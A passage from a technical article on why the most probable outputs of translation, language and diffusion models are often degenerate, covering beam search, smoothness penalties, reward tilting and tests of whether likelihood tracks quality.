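A bad mode does not prove that the rest of the distribution is bad. In their 2020 study, Eikema and Aziz trained models to translate German, Sinhala and Nepali to and from English. German had 5.9 million training pairs, and the other two languages had very few. For each input, they drew 1,000 ancestral samples and added up the probabilities of the distinct translations.

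| Test | Average probability covered by 1,000 samples | Inputs for which the samples included beam search's output |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out training data, all six directions | 16.4–57.8% | 54.3–92.2% |
| German–English news, both directions | 6.9–9.1% | 44.3–49.3% |
| Sinhala and Nepali test sets | 0.2–0.9% | 4.8–8.4% |

On the Sinhala and Nepali test sets, 1,000 samples covered less than 1% of the probability. In three of the four translation directions, all 1,000 samples were different for at least 84% of inputs. The beam search translation was usually too rare to appear among the samples.

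The empty translation was rare too. Depending on the translation direction, it appeared at least once for between 2.8% and 33.3% of test inputs, and for those inputs it appeared about 1.2 times in 1,000 samples. Eikema and Aziz did not run exact search, but they accept that the empty output may often have been the mode of their models. The most probable output can still appear only once in a thousand samples, just as 100 heads is the most probable result of flipping a heads-biased coin 100 times but can still be rare.

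They also compared samples and beam outputs with human translations from the held-out data. The samples were fairly close to the human translations in length, vocabulary and word order, while the beam outputs differed more and were usually shorter. This is good evidence that the models had learned what translations are like in general, regardless of what their most probable outputs were like.

A degenerate most probable output is not an argument for returning one random sample. On the test sets, the average METEOR scores were 22.4 for one sample, 28.6 for beam search and 28.8 for MBR. On held-out data, where the models were more certain, the averages were 25.9, 29.4 and 30.2, a narrower spread in the same order.

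### Competing explanations

Eikema and Aziz blame the decision rule. They argue that when a model spreads its probability over thousands of translations, the mode has so little of it that choosing it is essentially arbitrary. In *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022) tested how much the number of acceptable answers matters. They trained the same architecture on translation and on grammar correction. They measured ambiguity as the average number of edits needed to turn one human answer into another for the same input, relative to length. Translation was much more ambiguous than grammar correction.

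In grammar correction, the most probable output (the mode) held about 40% of the probability on average. Beam search always found the mode at widths above 10, and quality levelled off as the beam widened. In translation, quality peaked at width 4 and then dropped sharply, and even a width of 500 missed the mode for more than 20% of sentences in every language pair. The drop in quality with wider beams, known as the beam search curse, is therefore not a general property of the architecture. Within each task, more ambiguous inputs also had flatter distributions.

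But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation. If a model spread its probability over good translations only, the most probable one might be arbitrary, but it would still be good. For the mode to be bad, some bad output must also be more probable than any single good one. The empty output is an obvious candidate because it has only one form, while the probability of good translations is split among many paraphrases.

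*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) found that a Chinese–English model's most probable translation was empty more often for longer source sentences. The empty translation's probability fell with source length, but the best full translation's probability fell faster. For example, if each extra token multiplies the best full translation's probability by 0.7, ten extra tokens divide it by about 35. The empty translation eventually becomes the most probable output unless its probability falls just as fast.

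A mode can also be bad without being short. Eikema and Aziz describe an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people rated texts of the same length. The ratings rose with likelihood up to a point and then fell, and length cannot explain the fall.

A third explanation is that the model is wrong. A competent translator almost never leaves the output empty, so a probability of one in a thousand for the empty output is far too high. According to *Mode recovery in neural autoregressive sequence modeling* (2021), the training data for the models that Stahlberg and Byrne studied contained no empty translations. If so, the probability came from the way the networks generalise. The lower rate of empty modes in the larger Transformer also fits this explanation. Models can misrank non-empty outputs too. In one example from *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021), the model ranked the empty translation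 first and the best translation tenth.

Eikema (2024), in *The Effect of Generalisation on the Inadequacy of the Mode*, considers all the existing explanations incomplete. He argues that having to handle contexts it has never seen makes a model spread its probability, which produces inadequate modes. He does not claim that good modes are impossible, only that nobody should expect them. This is a position paper rather than an experiment. Its account overlaps with the model-error explanation, since both attribute the problem to how the network behaves where it has no data.

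### How a little noise can spoil the mode

Yoshida and colleagues argue that a bad mode can appear even in a model with no errors at all. Suppose an input has 20 equally good translations, and that a fraction $\epsilon$ of the training examples are replaced by one of 10 bad outputs, chosen at random. A perfect model reproduces these proportions. Each good translation has probability $(1-\epsilon)/20$ and each bad output has $\epsilon/10$, so the mode is good as long as

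$$\frac{\epsilon}{10}<\frac{1-\epsilon}{20},\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \epsilon<\frac13$$

A third of the data would have to be noise before the mode was a bad output. If the task is instead to write the abstract of a scientific paper, and there are $2^{100}$ equally good abstracts, the same calculation gives a limit of about $7.9\times10^{-30}$. If even one training example in a trillion is noise, the mode of a perfect model is a bad output, although sampling from that model gives a bad output only once in a trillion draws.

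They call such outputs low-entropy distractors. One can become the mode with very little total probability, because it shares that probability with few alternatives. Copying the input is a realistic case, since each input has exactly one copy. Ott and colleagues found copied sentences in translation data in 2018, and *Leveraging Sentence Similarity in Natural Language Generation* (2019) credits them with showing that these copies cause at least part of the loss in translation quality from large beams. A copy is about as long as a real translation, so length normalisation does not remove it.

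A different kind of noise harms sampling instead. In a perfect model of 100-word stories where each word has a 10% chance of being misspelled, a random sample has ten errors on average, and only about one in 38,000 has none. (The paper puts this chance at $10^{-100}$, but that is the chance that every word is wrong.) The mode has no errors, because the correct spelling of each word is more probable than any misspelling. Truncation and low temperatures protect sampling from this kind of noise, and Yoshida and colleagues point out that searches for the mode have no equally general protection from the kind that harms them.

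The argument shows what can happen to a perfect model, but it doesn't show that contamination caused the empty modes of 2019. If those models were never trained on an empty translation, something else caused the empty modes. The cause may matter less in practice, because a small error in the model has the same effect as a small amount of noise in the data.

### Removing the bad outputs before searching

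If good outputs are only slightly less probable than a few distractors, a search that excludes the distractors should find the good outputs. Yoshida and colleagues tested this by searching for the most probable output of a given length. For a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand, the most probable output overall was empty, with a log-probability of −7.91. The most probable 12-token translation was "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", at −9.60. The empty output was about five times as probable as this good translation, but a sampler would produce it only once in about 2,700 draws.

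Most of the modes found by exact search at a fixed length were fluent and relevant, provided the length allowed a full sentence. A model that wrote endings for short stories gave similar results. This is fairly strong evidence that high-probability outputs are not inherently bad. However, the search takes so much computation that the experiments stopped at 12 tokens, and longer outputs leave more room for other faults.

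For longer outputs they used beam search with a classifier. The classifier reads a partial output and estimates the probability that the finished one will have a desired attribute $a$. Bayes' rule then gives the score of a partial output $y_{1:t}$:

$$\log p(y_{1:t}\mid x)+\log P(a\mid x,\,y_{1:t})$$

The first term is the usual beam score, and the second lowers the score of partial outputs that are likely to end badly. With a beam of 5 and the human translation's length as the target, this method found the more probable output 62.5% of the time, compared with 26.4% for a beam search that couldn't stop before reaching that length. Its translations also scored higher on BLEURT, a learned measure of similarity to a human translation (63.9 against 59.9), while BLEU was almost the same.

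They then applied it to LLaMA-7B, a general language model without instruction training. The attribute was a reward model score above a threshold, so they were searching for the mode of a reward-tilted distribution, as in the earlier example of inoffensive text. On 248 prompts, human raters preferred the conditioned output 55.0% of the time and the ordinary beam output 30.5% of the time.

The improvement did not come only from avoiding empty answers. When ordinary beam search returned a non-empty answer, the conditioned output still had the higher reward 59.9% of the time and the lower reward 19% of the time. But Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't separate the two effects, because a reward model rewards general quality as well as penalising degenerate text. They also used a compressed version of the model, and they call the experiment suggestive.

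### Instruction-tuned and later models

Yoshida and colleagues extended exact search to models with 7 billion parameters by using less memory to store intermediate results. LLaMA-7B's most probable output was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 instructions. The rate was 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA fine-tuned on example responses. Part of the gap may come from the prompts, since LLaMA was prompted in a format designed for Alpaca.

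The fine-tuned models had other kinds of bad mode. For 46 of the 1,000 instructions, Alpaca's mode was a placeholder meaning "no output", and Guanaco's was often a fragment of the prompt. Instructions with one short factual answer tended to have sensible modes, while open-ended ones were more likely to have empty modes. Yoshida (2023), in *Making the Most of your Model*, found the same association when he measured entropy from samples. In both fine-tuned models, empty modes occurred mostly on prompts whose sampled answers had high surprisal.

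These models learned from examples without a reward, but the formula for the reward-tilted distribution suggests what a reward would change. In the bombing example, the good translation overtakes the empty output once its reward is $1.69\beta$ higher, which is 0.17 units at $\beta=0.1$. Almost any reward model would give it that much. A long, open-ended answer would need a gap of many units, as the full answer did to overtake a curt one. Reward training should therefore fix the most probable output on short, constrained tasks long before it does so on long, open-ended ones, unless training overshoots its target and concentrates the distribution much further.

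Later evidence on translation is more favourable to search. *Salute the Classic* (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 models to translate German into English, revisited the problems listed in *Six Challenges*, and concluded that the beam search problem may no longer apply to large language models. This doesn't show that the exact modes are sound, because beam search can return normal-looking translations even when the mode is empty, as it did with a beam width of 10 in 2019.

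Aboulalaâ reports that by 2026 developers had largely abandoned beam search in conversational and creative systems, because high-probability text is often short, repetitive or bland. The survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) warns that deterministic methods often produce repetitive text, but describes greedy decoding as still widely used and notes that Google used it for results in a report on its Gemini models. Its continued use is consistent with the older experiments, in which greedy decoding missed the mode most often and never returned an empty translation. None of these works measured the exact mode of a large reward-tuned model, so its quality is still unknown and developers have to test it on their own tasks.

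### Signs of a degenerate mode

We can quickly test for a degenerate mode without exact search. One pass through the network gives the probability that the model ends its output immediately after the prompt. If that is higher than the sequence probability of every output found so far, none of them is the mode. The same comparison works for a copy of the prompt or a stock refusal. All the probabilities should come from the unmodified model, at temperature 1 and without truncation. Passing this test does not prove that the mode is good, because a degenerate output that nobody tried may still be more probable.

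In a reward-tuned model, a degenerate output can come from the prior or from an error in the reward model, and the two causes need different remedies. Dividing the output's probability after tuning by its probability before tuning helps to tell them apart. This ratio was below 1 for the stock reply, which came from the prior, and far above 1 for the mis-scored output. Because reward models make such errors, the quality scores in the checks below should come from people or from a measure not used in training.

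| Sign | How to check | How to interpret it |
|---|---|---|
| Empty or very short outputs | Compare output length with that of human answers at several beam widths | Outputs that shrink as the beam widens indicate length bias, which length normalisation may reduce |
| Copying | Measure the overlap between each output and its prompt | Copies have a normal length, so length normalisation won't help; look for copies in the training data |
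| Loops | Count repeated phrases, and look for long runs of tokens with probabilities near 1 | A loop costs little probability once it starts, so a search has no reason to leave it; reasoning models can loop too |
| Quality that falls as search improves | Plot log-probability and quality at widths of 1, 4, 10, 30 and 100 | Rising log-probability with falling quality indicates a bad mode; if both are level, score the empty output and a copy of the prompt before trusting the mode |

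## Preferring smooth outputs: what it assumes and where it fails

Another way to repair the search for the most probable output, besides length normalisation and classifiers, is to prefer smooth outputs, whose tokens all have similar surprisal.

The idea comes from the uniform information density hypothesis in linguistics, which says that speakers who can phrase a message in several grammatical ways prefer the phrasing that spreads information most evenly. One example is the optional "that" in "How big is the family (that) you cook for?" Without it, the word "you" both marks the start of a new clause and provides part of its content. Adding "that" splits this information between two words.

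### Two outputs with the same probability

Suppose two outputs have five tokens each. The surprisals are 2, 2, 2, 2 and 2 bits in the first, and 0, 0, 8, 1 and 1 bits in the second. Both add up to 10 bits, so both outputs have a probability of $2^{-10}$, or 1 in 1,024, and a search for the mode has no reason to prefer either. A smoothness penalty breaks the tie. The search now maximises

$$\log p(y\mid x)-\lambda R(y)$$

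where $R(y)$ is larger for less smooth outputs and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, tried these four penalties, among others. In the formulas, $u_t$ is the surprisal of token $t$, $\mu$ is the mean surprisal, $n$ is the number of tokens and $u_0=0$.

| Penalty | $R(y)$ | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 8, 1, 1 |
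|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | $\frac1n\sum_t(u_t-\mu)^2$ | 0 | 9.2 |
| Local consistency | $\frac1n\sum_t(u_t-u_{t-1})^2$ | 0.8 | 22.6 |
| Maximum | $\max_t u_t$ | 2 | 8 |
| Squared | $\sum_t u_t^2$ | 20 | 66 |

All four favour the even output. A strong enough penalty also favours an even output that is less probable than the uneven one. For example, five tokens of 2.4 bits each total 12 bits, which makes that output a quarter as probable as the uneven one. The variance penalty ranks it higher when $\lambda$ exceeds 2/9.2, or about 0.22.

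The squared penalty equals $n$ times the sum of the variance and the squared mean of the token surprisals, so it penalises outputs whose tokens are all fairly surprising as well as uneven ones. When the total surprisal is fixed, it also favours longer outputs, which counteracts length bias. For example, 10 bits spread evenly gives a penalty of 20 over five tokens and 10 over ten tokens.

### Beam search as a search for smooth outputs

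Meister and colleagues wanted to know why beam search produces good translations when exact search does not. They looked for a penalty that would make beam search's output the exact optimum. For greedy decoding, which is beam search with a width of 1, the penalty is

$$R_{\text{greedy}}(y)=\sum_t\Big(u_t(y_t)-\min_{y'}u_t(y')\Big)^2$$

This penalty measures how much more surprising each token is than the most probable token at that step. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, the penalty for any departure from the most probable token outweighs any possible gain, so the optimum is the greedy output. A similar penalty on sets of $k$ partial outputs gives beam search with width $k$.

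The proof doesn't show that beam search produces even surprisal. If eight next tokens are equally likely, the greedy choice has a surprisal of 3 bits and no greedy penalty, so a greedy output could alternate between 0 and 3 bits. The link to evenness is an observation about translation, where exact search sometimes accepts a very surprising token because it leads to a short or easy continuation. In the extreme case, exact search ends the translation at the first step. A narrow beam usually drops such tokens immediately. Meister and colleagues add that top-k and nucleus sampling also remove many high-surprisal tokens.

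They tested the penalties on German–English and English–French translation. With exact search, a stronger greedy penalty raised BLEU until it approached the score of beam search with a well-chosen beam width. BLEU was also higher when the standard deviation of surprisal within each sentence was lower. They call this relationship strong, but show it in plots and give no correlation coefficient.

The penalties also largely removed the beam search curse. On 1,000 English–French sentences, the BLEU score of ordinary beam search fell from 36.4 at width 5 to 14.7 at width 500. With smoothness penalties, the scores at width 500 were between 36.0 and 36.4. But length normalisation alone scored 35.1 at that width, so most of the recovery did not require a smoothness penalty.

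Variance and local consistency, the purest measures of evenness, helped least of the five penalties. The researchers suggest this is because these two don't also penalise high surprisal. When they tuned all five weights together, the best setting used only the greedy and squared penalties.

The empty translation in the earlier bombing example shows how the squared and variance penalties differ. Its only token is the end token, which has a surprisal of 7.91 nats, so its squared penalty is 62.6. The good 12-token translation would have a squared penalty below 8 if its 9.60 nats were spread evenly across its tokens. But a single number has zero variance, so the empty translation's variance penalty is above zero only if the calculation includes the start marker, which has a surprisal of 0.

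*On the Depth between Beam Search and Exhaustive Search for Text Generation* (Jinnai, Morimura and Honda, 2023) reports a case where better translations had less even surprisals. Its version of beam search also considers the most probable continuation over the next few tokens when choosing which partial outputs to keep. Looking two tokens ahead gave the best overall BLEU on 100 English–French sentences, although the surprisals were less even than with ordinary beam search. Looking three tokens ahead found still more probable translations but improved BLEU less. Jinnai and colleagues suggest that quality depends on a balance between probability and evenness. The sample is small, but it shows that evenness alone does not explain translation quality.

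### Why smoothness does not exclude loops

A repetition loop is very smooth because its tokens soon have probabilities near 1, and so almost no surprisal. A loop of 1,000 tokens at 0.01 bits each has a total surprisal of 10 bits, so it is as probable as each of the two five-token outputs above. Its variance is 0, its maximum is 0.01 and its squared penalty is 0.1. None of the four penalties ranks it below the even output.

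In real outputs, a repetitive loop follows ordinary text, and its first repetition may be surprising. But every further repetition makes the whole output look smoother. Suppose the surprisal of 20 ordinary tokens alternates between 0 and 4 bits, which gives a variance of 4. Adding 180 loop tokens with almost no surprisal lowers the variance of the whole output to about 0.76.

This doesn't refute the linguistic hypothesis, which is about different ways of expressing the same message. Meister and colleagues argue that the message stays roughly the same in translation, because probable translations of a sentence tend to have similar content. A loop and a real answer to an open-ended question have very different content, so comparing their smoothness does little to show which is better.

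Comparing each token's surprisal with the model's next-token entropy would not catch the loop either. If the model gives the next token in the loop a probability near 1, both numbers are near 0, so the loop looks typical at every step. Anyone who uses a smoothness penalty therefore needs a separate check for repetition.

### Reasoning depends on a few uncertain tokens

In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured the next-token entropy at more than a million positions in the reasoning that Qwen3-8B wrote before answering competition mathematics problems. The entropy was below 0.01 at about half the positions and above 0.672 at only 20% of them.

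Wang and colleagues call the most uncertain positions forks. These often held words such as "however", "suppose" and "wait", which can begin a new line of reasoning. The most predictable tokens mostly completed words, code or formulas. Lowering the temperature only at forks reduced accuracy much more than lowering it only elsewhere. Raising the temperature at forks worked much better than raising it elsewhere, which could produce nonsense. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, likewise found that resampling from points where entropy jumps led to more varied final answers.

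Reward training left this pattern mostly intact. Wang and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen3-14B with a reward for correct final answers, then compared the 20% most uncertain positions before and after training. About 87% of them were the same. Entropy tended to rise most where it was already high and changed little at predictable positions.

They then trained models using only the updates from the most uncertain 20% of tokens. Compared with training on every token, this raised the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 45.6% to 56.7%. The 8-billion-parameter model improved by less than one point. Training it on the other 80% made its performance much worse.

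The reward came from an automatic check of the final answer, so a learned reward model might have a different effect. The increase at forks may also depend partly on the training method, which had no KL penalty and included a technique that encourages entropy to rise.

In models like these, a token-level smoothness penalty would probably remove useful choices. Suppose one continuation at a fork has probability 0.6 and another has probability 0.1. Their surprisals are 0.74 and 3.32 bits, a difference of 2.6 bits. The squared penalty at $\lambda=1$ increases the difference in their scores to 13.1 bits. If the less probable continuation is a "wait" that leads the model to correct a mistake, the rest of the output has to offset a difference five times as large for the search to choose it. The temperature experiment is indirect evidence that this would reduce accuracy, since a lower temperature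 also favours the most probable branch. None of these studies tested a smoothness penalty directly.

Smoothness between whole steps of reasoning may be more useful. Gwak, Son and Kim (2025), in *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning*, averaged the entropy within each step, with steps separated by blank lines. They measured the variance across all steps and counted unusually large jumps between neighbouring ones. In correct solutions, entropy tended to fluctuate early and then fall towards zero as the model converged on an answer. Incorrect solutions had a flatter, noisier pattern with occasional spikes. A variance penalty would penalise correct solutions for this fall in entropy.

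In one experiment, three models each generated five solutions per question on four mathematics benchmarks. Selecting the smoothest solution, the one with the fewest jumps, beat selecting the one with the most jumps in 10 of the 12 model-benchmark combinations and tied in the other two. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the 2025 AIME, accuracy was 53% with the fewest jumps, 27% with the most, and 40% on average across all solutions.

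The results for overall variance were less consistent. High variance beat low variance in 7 of the 12 combinations, including all four for the Qwen-7B model, but low variance did better on three of the four benchmarks for the Llama-8B model. *Revisiting the UID Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025) instead reports that high overall variance strongly predicted correct reasoning, while smoothness between neighbouring steps had mixed effects. Neither measure is reliable enough to use on a new model without first testing the measure on that model.

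### High-density images lack detail

A smooth image has little fine detail, which is a different property from even surprisal. But image models raise a similar question about what the most probable outputs look like. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. The pixel values are continuous, so any exact image has probability zero. The model instead defines a probability density over images, and the probability of a small region is roughly the density there multiplied by the region's volume.

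*Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg, 2024) presents a way to find images with unusually high density. The method runs the ordinary random process until the image reaches a chosen noise level, then uses a deterministic rule to remove the remaining noise and move towards the most probable clean image, given the noisy one. The rule is approximate unless the data are Gaussian. An exact version would need at least 6,000 times as much computation per step as one evaluation of the network, even on CIFAR-10's small images.

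On CIFAR-10, the high-density image always had a higher density than all 512 ordinary samples that started from the same noisy image. In larger models, the kind of image produced depended on when the deterministic rule took over. Switching early, while a lot of noise remained, tended to produce blank images. Switching at moderate noise produced cartoon-like images, although the training data contained no cartoons, and switching late produced blurry ones. Stable Diffusion 2.1, which works on compressed representations of images instead of pixels, also produced cartoon-like and blurry images.

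For a model of faces, the negative log-density averaged 1.01 bits per colour value for ordinary samples and −4.01 for one set of high-density images. (Negative values are possible because a density can exceed 1.) Each image has 256 × 256 × 3 colour values, so the gap for a whole image is nearly a million bits. In practice, ordinary sampling still never produces these high-density images, because they occupy so little volume. Similarly, an all-heads sequence of coin tosses is rare because it is only one of many possible sequences.

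Karczewski and colleagues also blurred 192 real face photographs by different amounts, and more blur always raised the density. Across 1,344 images, log-density had a 97% correlation with how small the compressed PNG file was, a measure of how little information the image contained. However, six-sevenths of those images were deliberately blurred, which both shrinks the file and raises the density, so the correlation among ordinary photographs could be much weaker.

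Searching for the highest density favours images without detail, even if nobody would choose them over an ordinary sample. One explanation is that detailed images can vary in more independent ways. A face with visible pores and strands of hair has many close alternatives that differ slightly in each detail, so the model has to spread its probability among them, while a blurred face has far fewer alternatives to share it with.

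### The peak of a density depends on the coordinates

Continuous outputs have a further problem, which is that the location of the highest density depends on how we measure them. Suppose the logarithm of a light's intensity follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its density is highest at 0, which corresponds to an intensity of 1. But if we measure the intensity $x$ directly, the density is

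$$p(x)=\frac{1}{x\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-(\ln x)^2/2}$$

which is highest at $x=e^{-1}\approx0.37$. The factor $1/x$ appears because equal intervals on the logarithmic scale cover narrower ranges of intensity when the light is dim. Probabilities of regions do not change. The intensity falls between 0.37 and 1 about 34% of the time on either scale. So a sampler gives the same results in both coordinates, while a search for the highest density gives different ones.

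Token sequences don't have this problem, because each sequence has its own probability and there is no volume to rescale. Giving every sequence a new label leaves the mode unchanged. (The mode can change if we combine sequences, for instance by adding up the probabilities of different token sequences that spell the same text.)

Smoothness depends on how we divide the text into tokens, so the same text can be smooth under one tokeniser and uneven under another. If we merge the first two tokens of the even output above, and also the last two, the surprisals become 4, 2 and 4 bits. The total is still 10 bits, so the sequence probability is the same, but the variance rises from 0 to about 0.9.

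Even with a reward, the image that maximises $\log p+r/\beta$ can depend on the coordinates used to represent images, because $p$ is a density and its value can change with the coordinates. A developer who searches for this maximum therefore has to choose the coordinates as well as the reward and $\beta$. Sampling does not require this choice. The reward depends only on the image, so the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is the same in every coordinate system, and a correct sampler draws from the same reward-tilted distribution of images.

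## Testing whether likelihood tracks quality in a tuned model

Length normalisation, classifiers and smoothness penalties all correct a search for probable outputs, but they still rely on the assumption that more probable answers tend to be better. Developers can test this assumption on their own model before choosing a decoding method. They first need to decide what to compare, because the claim that likelihood tracks quality can mean three things.

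### Three different comparisons

| What to compare | Question | Use of a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to different prompts | Are the more probable answers right more often? | Flagging doubtful answers for a person to check |
| Several answers to one prompt | Is the more probable answer the better one? | Choosing among samples by likelihood |
| Decoders or their settings | Does a decoder that finds more probable answers also find better ones? | Choosing a wider beam or a lower temperature |

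Likelihood can track quality across different prompts without tracking it among answers to the same prompt. Suppose half the prompts in a test are easy and half are hard. On easy prompts the model is right 90% of the time, and its answers have log-probabilities near −10. On hard prompts it is right 20% of the time, and the log-probabilities are near −60. Within each prompt, right and wrong answers have the same log-probability. Likelihood then tracks accuracy across prompts because it separates the easy ones from the hard ones. But picking the most probable of 32 answers to each prompt gives an accuracy of 55%, the same as picking one at random.

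Mode-seeking methods only compare answers to the same prompt, so only differences within a prompt can help them. A formula from Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, makes this precise. Let $p_\alpha$ be the distribution obtained by raising whole-sequence probabilities to a power $\alpha$ and renormalising, so that a larger $\alpha$ favours probable answers more. If $f(y)$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then for a single prompt

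$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{p_\alpha}[f(y)]=\mathrm{Cov}_{p_\alpha}\big(f(y),\,\log p(y)\big)$$

The left side is the rate at which accuracy changes as $\alpha$ grows. The right side is positive when correct answers to that prompt have a higher average log-probability than wrong ones. Accuracy on a whole benchmark changes at the average of these rates, so differences in likelihood between prompts don't affect it.

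The covariance can change sign as $\alpha$ changes. Suppose a prompt has one wrong answer with probability 0.2, six right answers with probability 0.1 each, and twenty wrong answers with probability 0.01 each. Accuracy is 60% at $\alpha=1$ and 63% at $\alpha=1.5$, but falls to 59% at $\alpha=2$ and 27% at $\alpha=4$. A positive correlation among ordinary samples is therefore evidence that mild sharpening helps, but not that searching for the mode does.

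In *Language Model Decoding as Likelihood-Utility Alignment*, Josifoski, Peyrard and colleagues (2022) tested models trained without a reward and found that whether likelihood tracks quality can depend on which outputs are compared. Across a translation model's final outputs for different sentences, the correlation between log-probability and BLEU was −0.56 under beam search and −0.52 under greedy decoding. Among the five best beam candidates for the same sentence, the correlation tended to be positive when the translations were good.

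They also tried to get non-toxic text from GPT-2. Among the candidates for high-likelihood outputs, the more probable ones tended to be less toxic. But the model concentrated its probability on toxic text, so they could not find good outputs using likelihood alone. The correlation between likelihood and quality measures how well likelihood ranks the candidates, so it can be high even when all of them are bad.

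### Results for 14 language models

Zenn and Geiping tested seven base models and seven post-trained versions from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, all with about 8 billion parameters or fewer. The six benchmarks covered mathematics (MATH500), science (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU), medicine (MedQA), programming (HumanEval) and instruction following (IFEval), with 445 to 500 prompts each.

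The eight decoders included low-temperature, top-k and nucleus sampling, and ε-sampling, which drops every token below a fixed probability. The others were beam search, two approximate samplers for the power distribution, and a version of best-of-N that returns the most probable of N samples instead of the one with the highest reward. Zenn and Geiping measured how log-probability related to correctness at four levels.

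| Level | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Within a dataset | The prompt, with the model and decoder fixed | Mostly positive for post-trained models and strongest on MATH500; negative for base models on IFEval |
| Within a prompt | 32 samples at temperature 0.25 | Centred on zero, except on MATH500, where the average was positive |
| Within a decoder | One setting, such as the number of samples | Log-probability could almost always be raised, but accuracy fell about as often as it rose |
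| Across decoders | The decoder, at its most accurate setting | No decoder reliably beat sampling at temperature 0.25 |

For the within-dataset results, answers were sorted by log-probability into ten equal groups, and the groups' average log-probabilities were correlated with their accuracies. On MATH500, the correlation for Qwen3-8B-Base was nearly perfect, but this statistic measures how straight the trend is, not how steep. If accuracy rose evenly from 50% in the least probable group to 59% in the most probable, the grouped correlation could be 1, while the correlation across individual answers would be only about 0.06. Rank correlations across individual answers showed the same pattern but were less extreme, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its apparent strength.

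The within-dataset correlation also tended to be higher where the model was more accurate. Across combinations of model, dataset and decoder, it correlated with accuracy at 0.66 for base models and 0.59 for post-trained ones. Likelihood is therefore less useful for finding mistakes on the tasks where a model is least accurate.

The within-prompt correlations varied widely, but some of that spread is noise. With 32 samples and no true relationship, a rank correlation has a standard deviation of about 0.18, so the individual values don't show that likelihood is misleading on some prompts and helpful on others. The averages near zero are better evidence because they combine many prompts. But sampling at temperature 0.25 makes samples more alike, and a narrow range of likelihoods can hide a relationship that would appear at temperature 1. The correlation tended to be more positive on prompts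 the model usually answered correctly, although the standard deviations were large and overlapped.

Majority voting on the low-temperature samples provides a practical check of the within-prompt result. If likelihood ranked answers to the same prompt well, giving extra weight to the more probable samples should improve accuracy, but it often lowered accuracy for the Qwen3 models. Zenn and Geiping also fine-tuned Qwen3 base models on outputs the models had generated with decoders that favour probable sequences. This often helped on MATH500, where likelihood and correctness were most closely related, and had mixed results elsewhere.

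The comparison across decoders favoured the alternatives because it used each one's best setting in hindsight. It is therefore good evidence that raising likelihood does not dependably raise accuracy. It is weaker evidence about searching for the mode, because beam search used widths of only 1 to 3 with length normalisation and often returned longer and less probable outputs than the other decoders.

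Length affected some of these results. When Zenn and Geiping replaced total log-probability with the average per token, the within-dataset rank correlations barely changed. Many of the comparisons between decoders changed sign, but in both directions, so there was still no consistent trend. Zenn and Geiping did not repeat the within-prompt test with the per-token average.

These findings have two limitations when applied to a current reward-tuned model. The experiments capped outputs at 3,072 tokens, and the main ones switched off Qwen3's extended reasoning because it often reached that limit. The comparison between base and post-trained models also doesn't isolate the effect of a reward, because post-training usually includes learning from example responses.

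### How a reward changes the correlation

The formula for the reward-tilted distribution predicts part of that effect. For a given prompt, the log-probability of an answer under the ideal tuned model is $\log p(y)+r(y)/\beta$ minus a constant. Adding a positive multiple of the reward to the prior log-probability can only raise its correlation with the reward.

For example, suppose that among the answers to one prompt, prior log-probability and reward are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 20 nats and 1 unit. The correlation between log-probability under the tuned model and reward is then

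$$\frac{1/\beta}{\sqrt{20^2+(1/\beta)^2}}$$

which is 0.05 at $\beta=1$ and 0.45 at $\beta=0.1$. It would be just as high if the reward model were wrong about what people want. A correlation between a tuned model's likelihood and its own reward may therefore show only that training worked.

Which model computes the likelihood also matters. Tan and colleagues studied a reward-tuned version of Llama 2 7B but measured the probability of its outputs under the prior model. This is a reasonable way to study what the reward changed, but a search in the tuned model uses that model's own probabilities, which can rank the same answers differently.

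### Simpson's paradox in one tuned model

Tan and colleagues generated two texts for each of 1,000 prompts with each of 25 sampling schemes, for a total of 50,000 texts. The schemes combined five kinds of sampler with five temperatures from 0.5 to 1.5. For each text, they recorded the prior log-probability and the score from the reward model used to train the tuned model.

The rank correlation between prior log-probability and reward was 0.38 across individual texts. When Tan and colleagues averaged both quantities over each corpus, the correlation between the averages was −0.93. Corpora sampled at higher temperatures had lower average log-probability and higher average reward.

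This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups reverses when we compare the groups themselves. Four invented texts are enough to reproduce it:

| Corpus | One text | Another text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | log-probability −80, reward 0 | log-probability −20, reward 2 | −50 and 1.0 |
| High temperature | log-probability −90, reward 0.2 | log-probability −30, reward 2.2 | −60 and 1.2 |

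Within each corpus, the more probable text has the higher reward, and the correlation between log-probability and reward across all four texts is 0.97. Yet the corpus with the lower average log-probability has the higher average reward. The two texts in each corpus differ by 60 nats in log-probability, while the corpus averages differ by only 10. The correlation therefore mostly reflects differences within corpora, which averaging removes.

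The correlation between averages is relevant to choosing a sampling scheme. In this model, schemes whose outputs were more probable under the prior tended to have lower rewards. The correlation of 0.38 is across individual texts, but it pools 1,000 prompts, so it cannot show whether the more probable of two answers to the same prompt is likely to be better. A more direct test would compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and count how often the more probable one had the higher reward.

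The corpus correlation of −0.93 also rests on less data than its 50,000 pairs of averages suggest. For each of 25 schemes, Tan and colleagues resampled the same set of 2,000 texts to create 2,000 corpora of 200,000 draws each, so the result is closer to a correlation across 25 observations. They also used total log-probability, which usually falls as texts get longer. If higher temperatures produced longer texts and the reward model favoured length, that alone could produce a negative trend.

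### What the proposition adds

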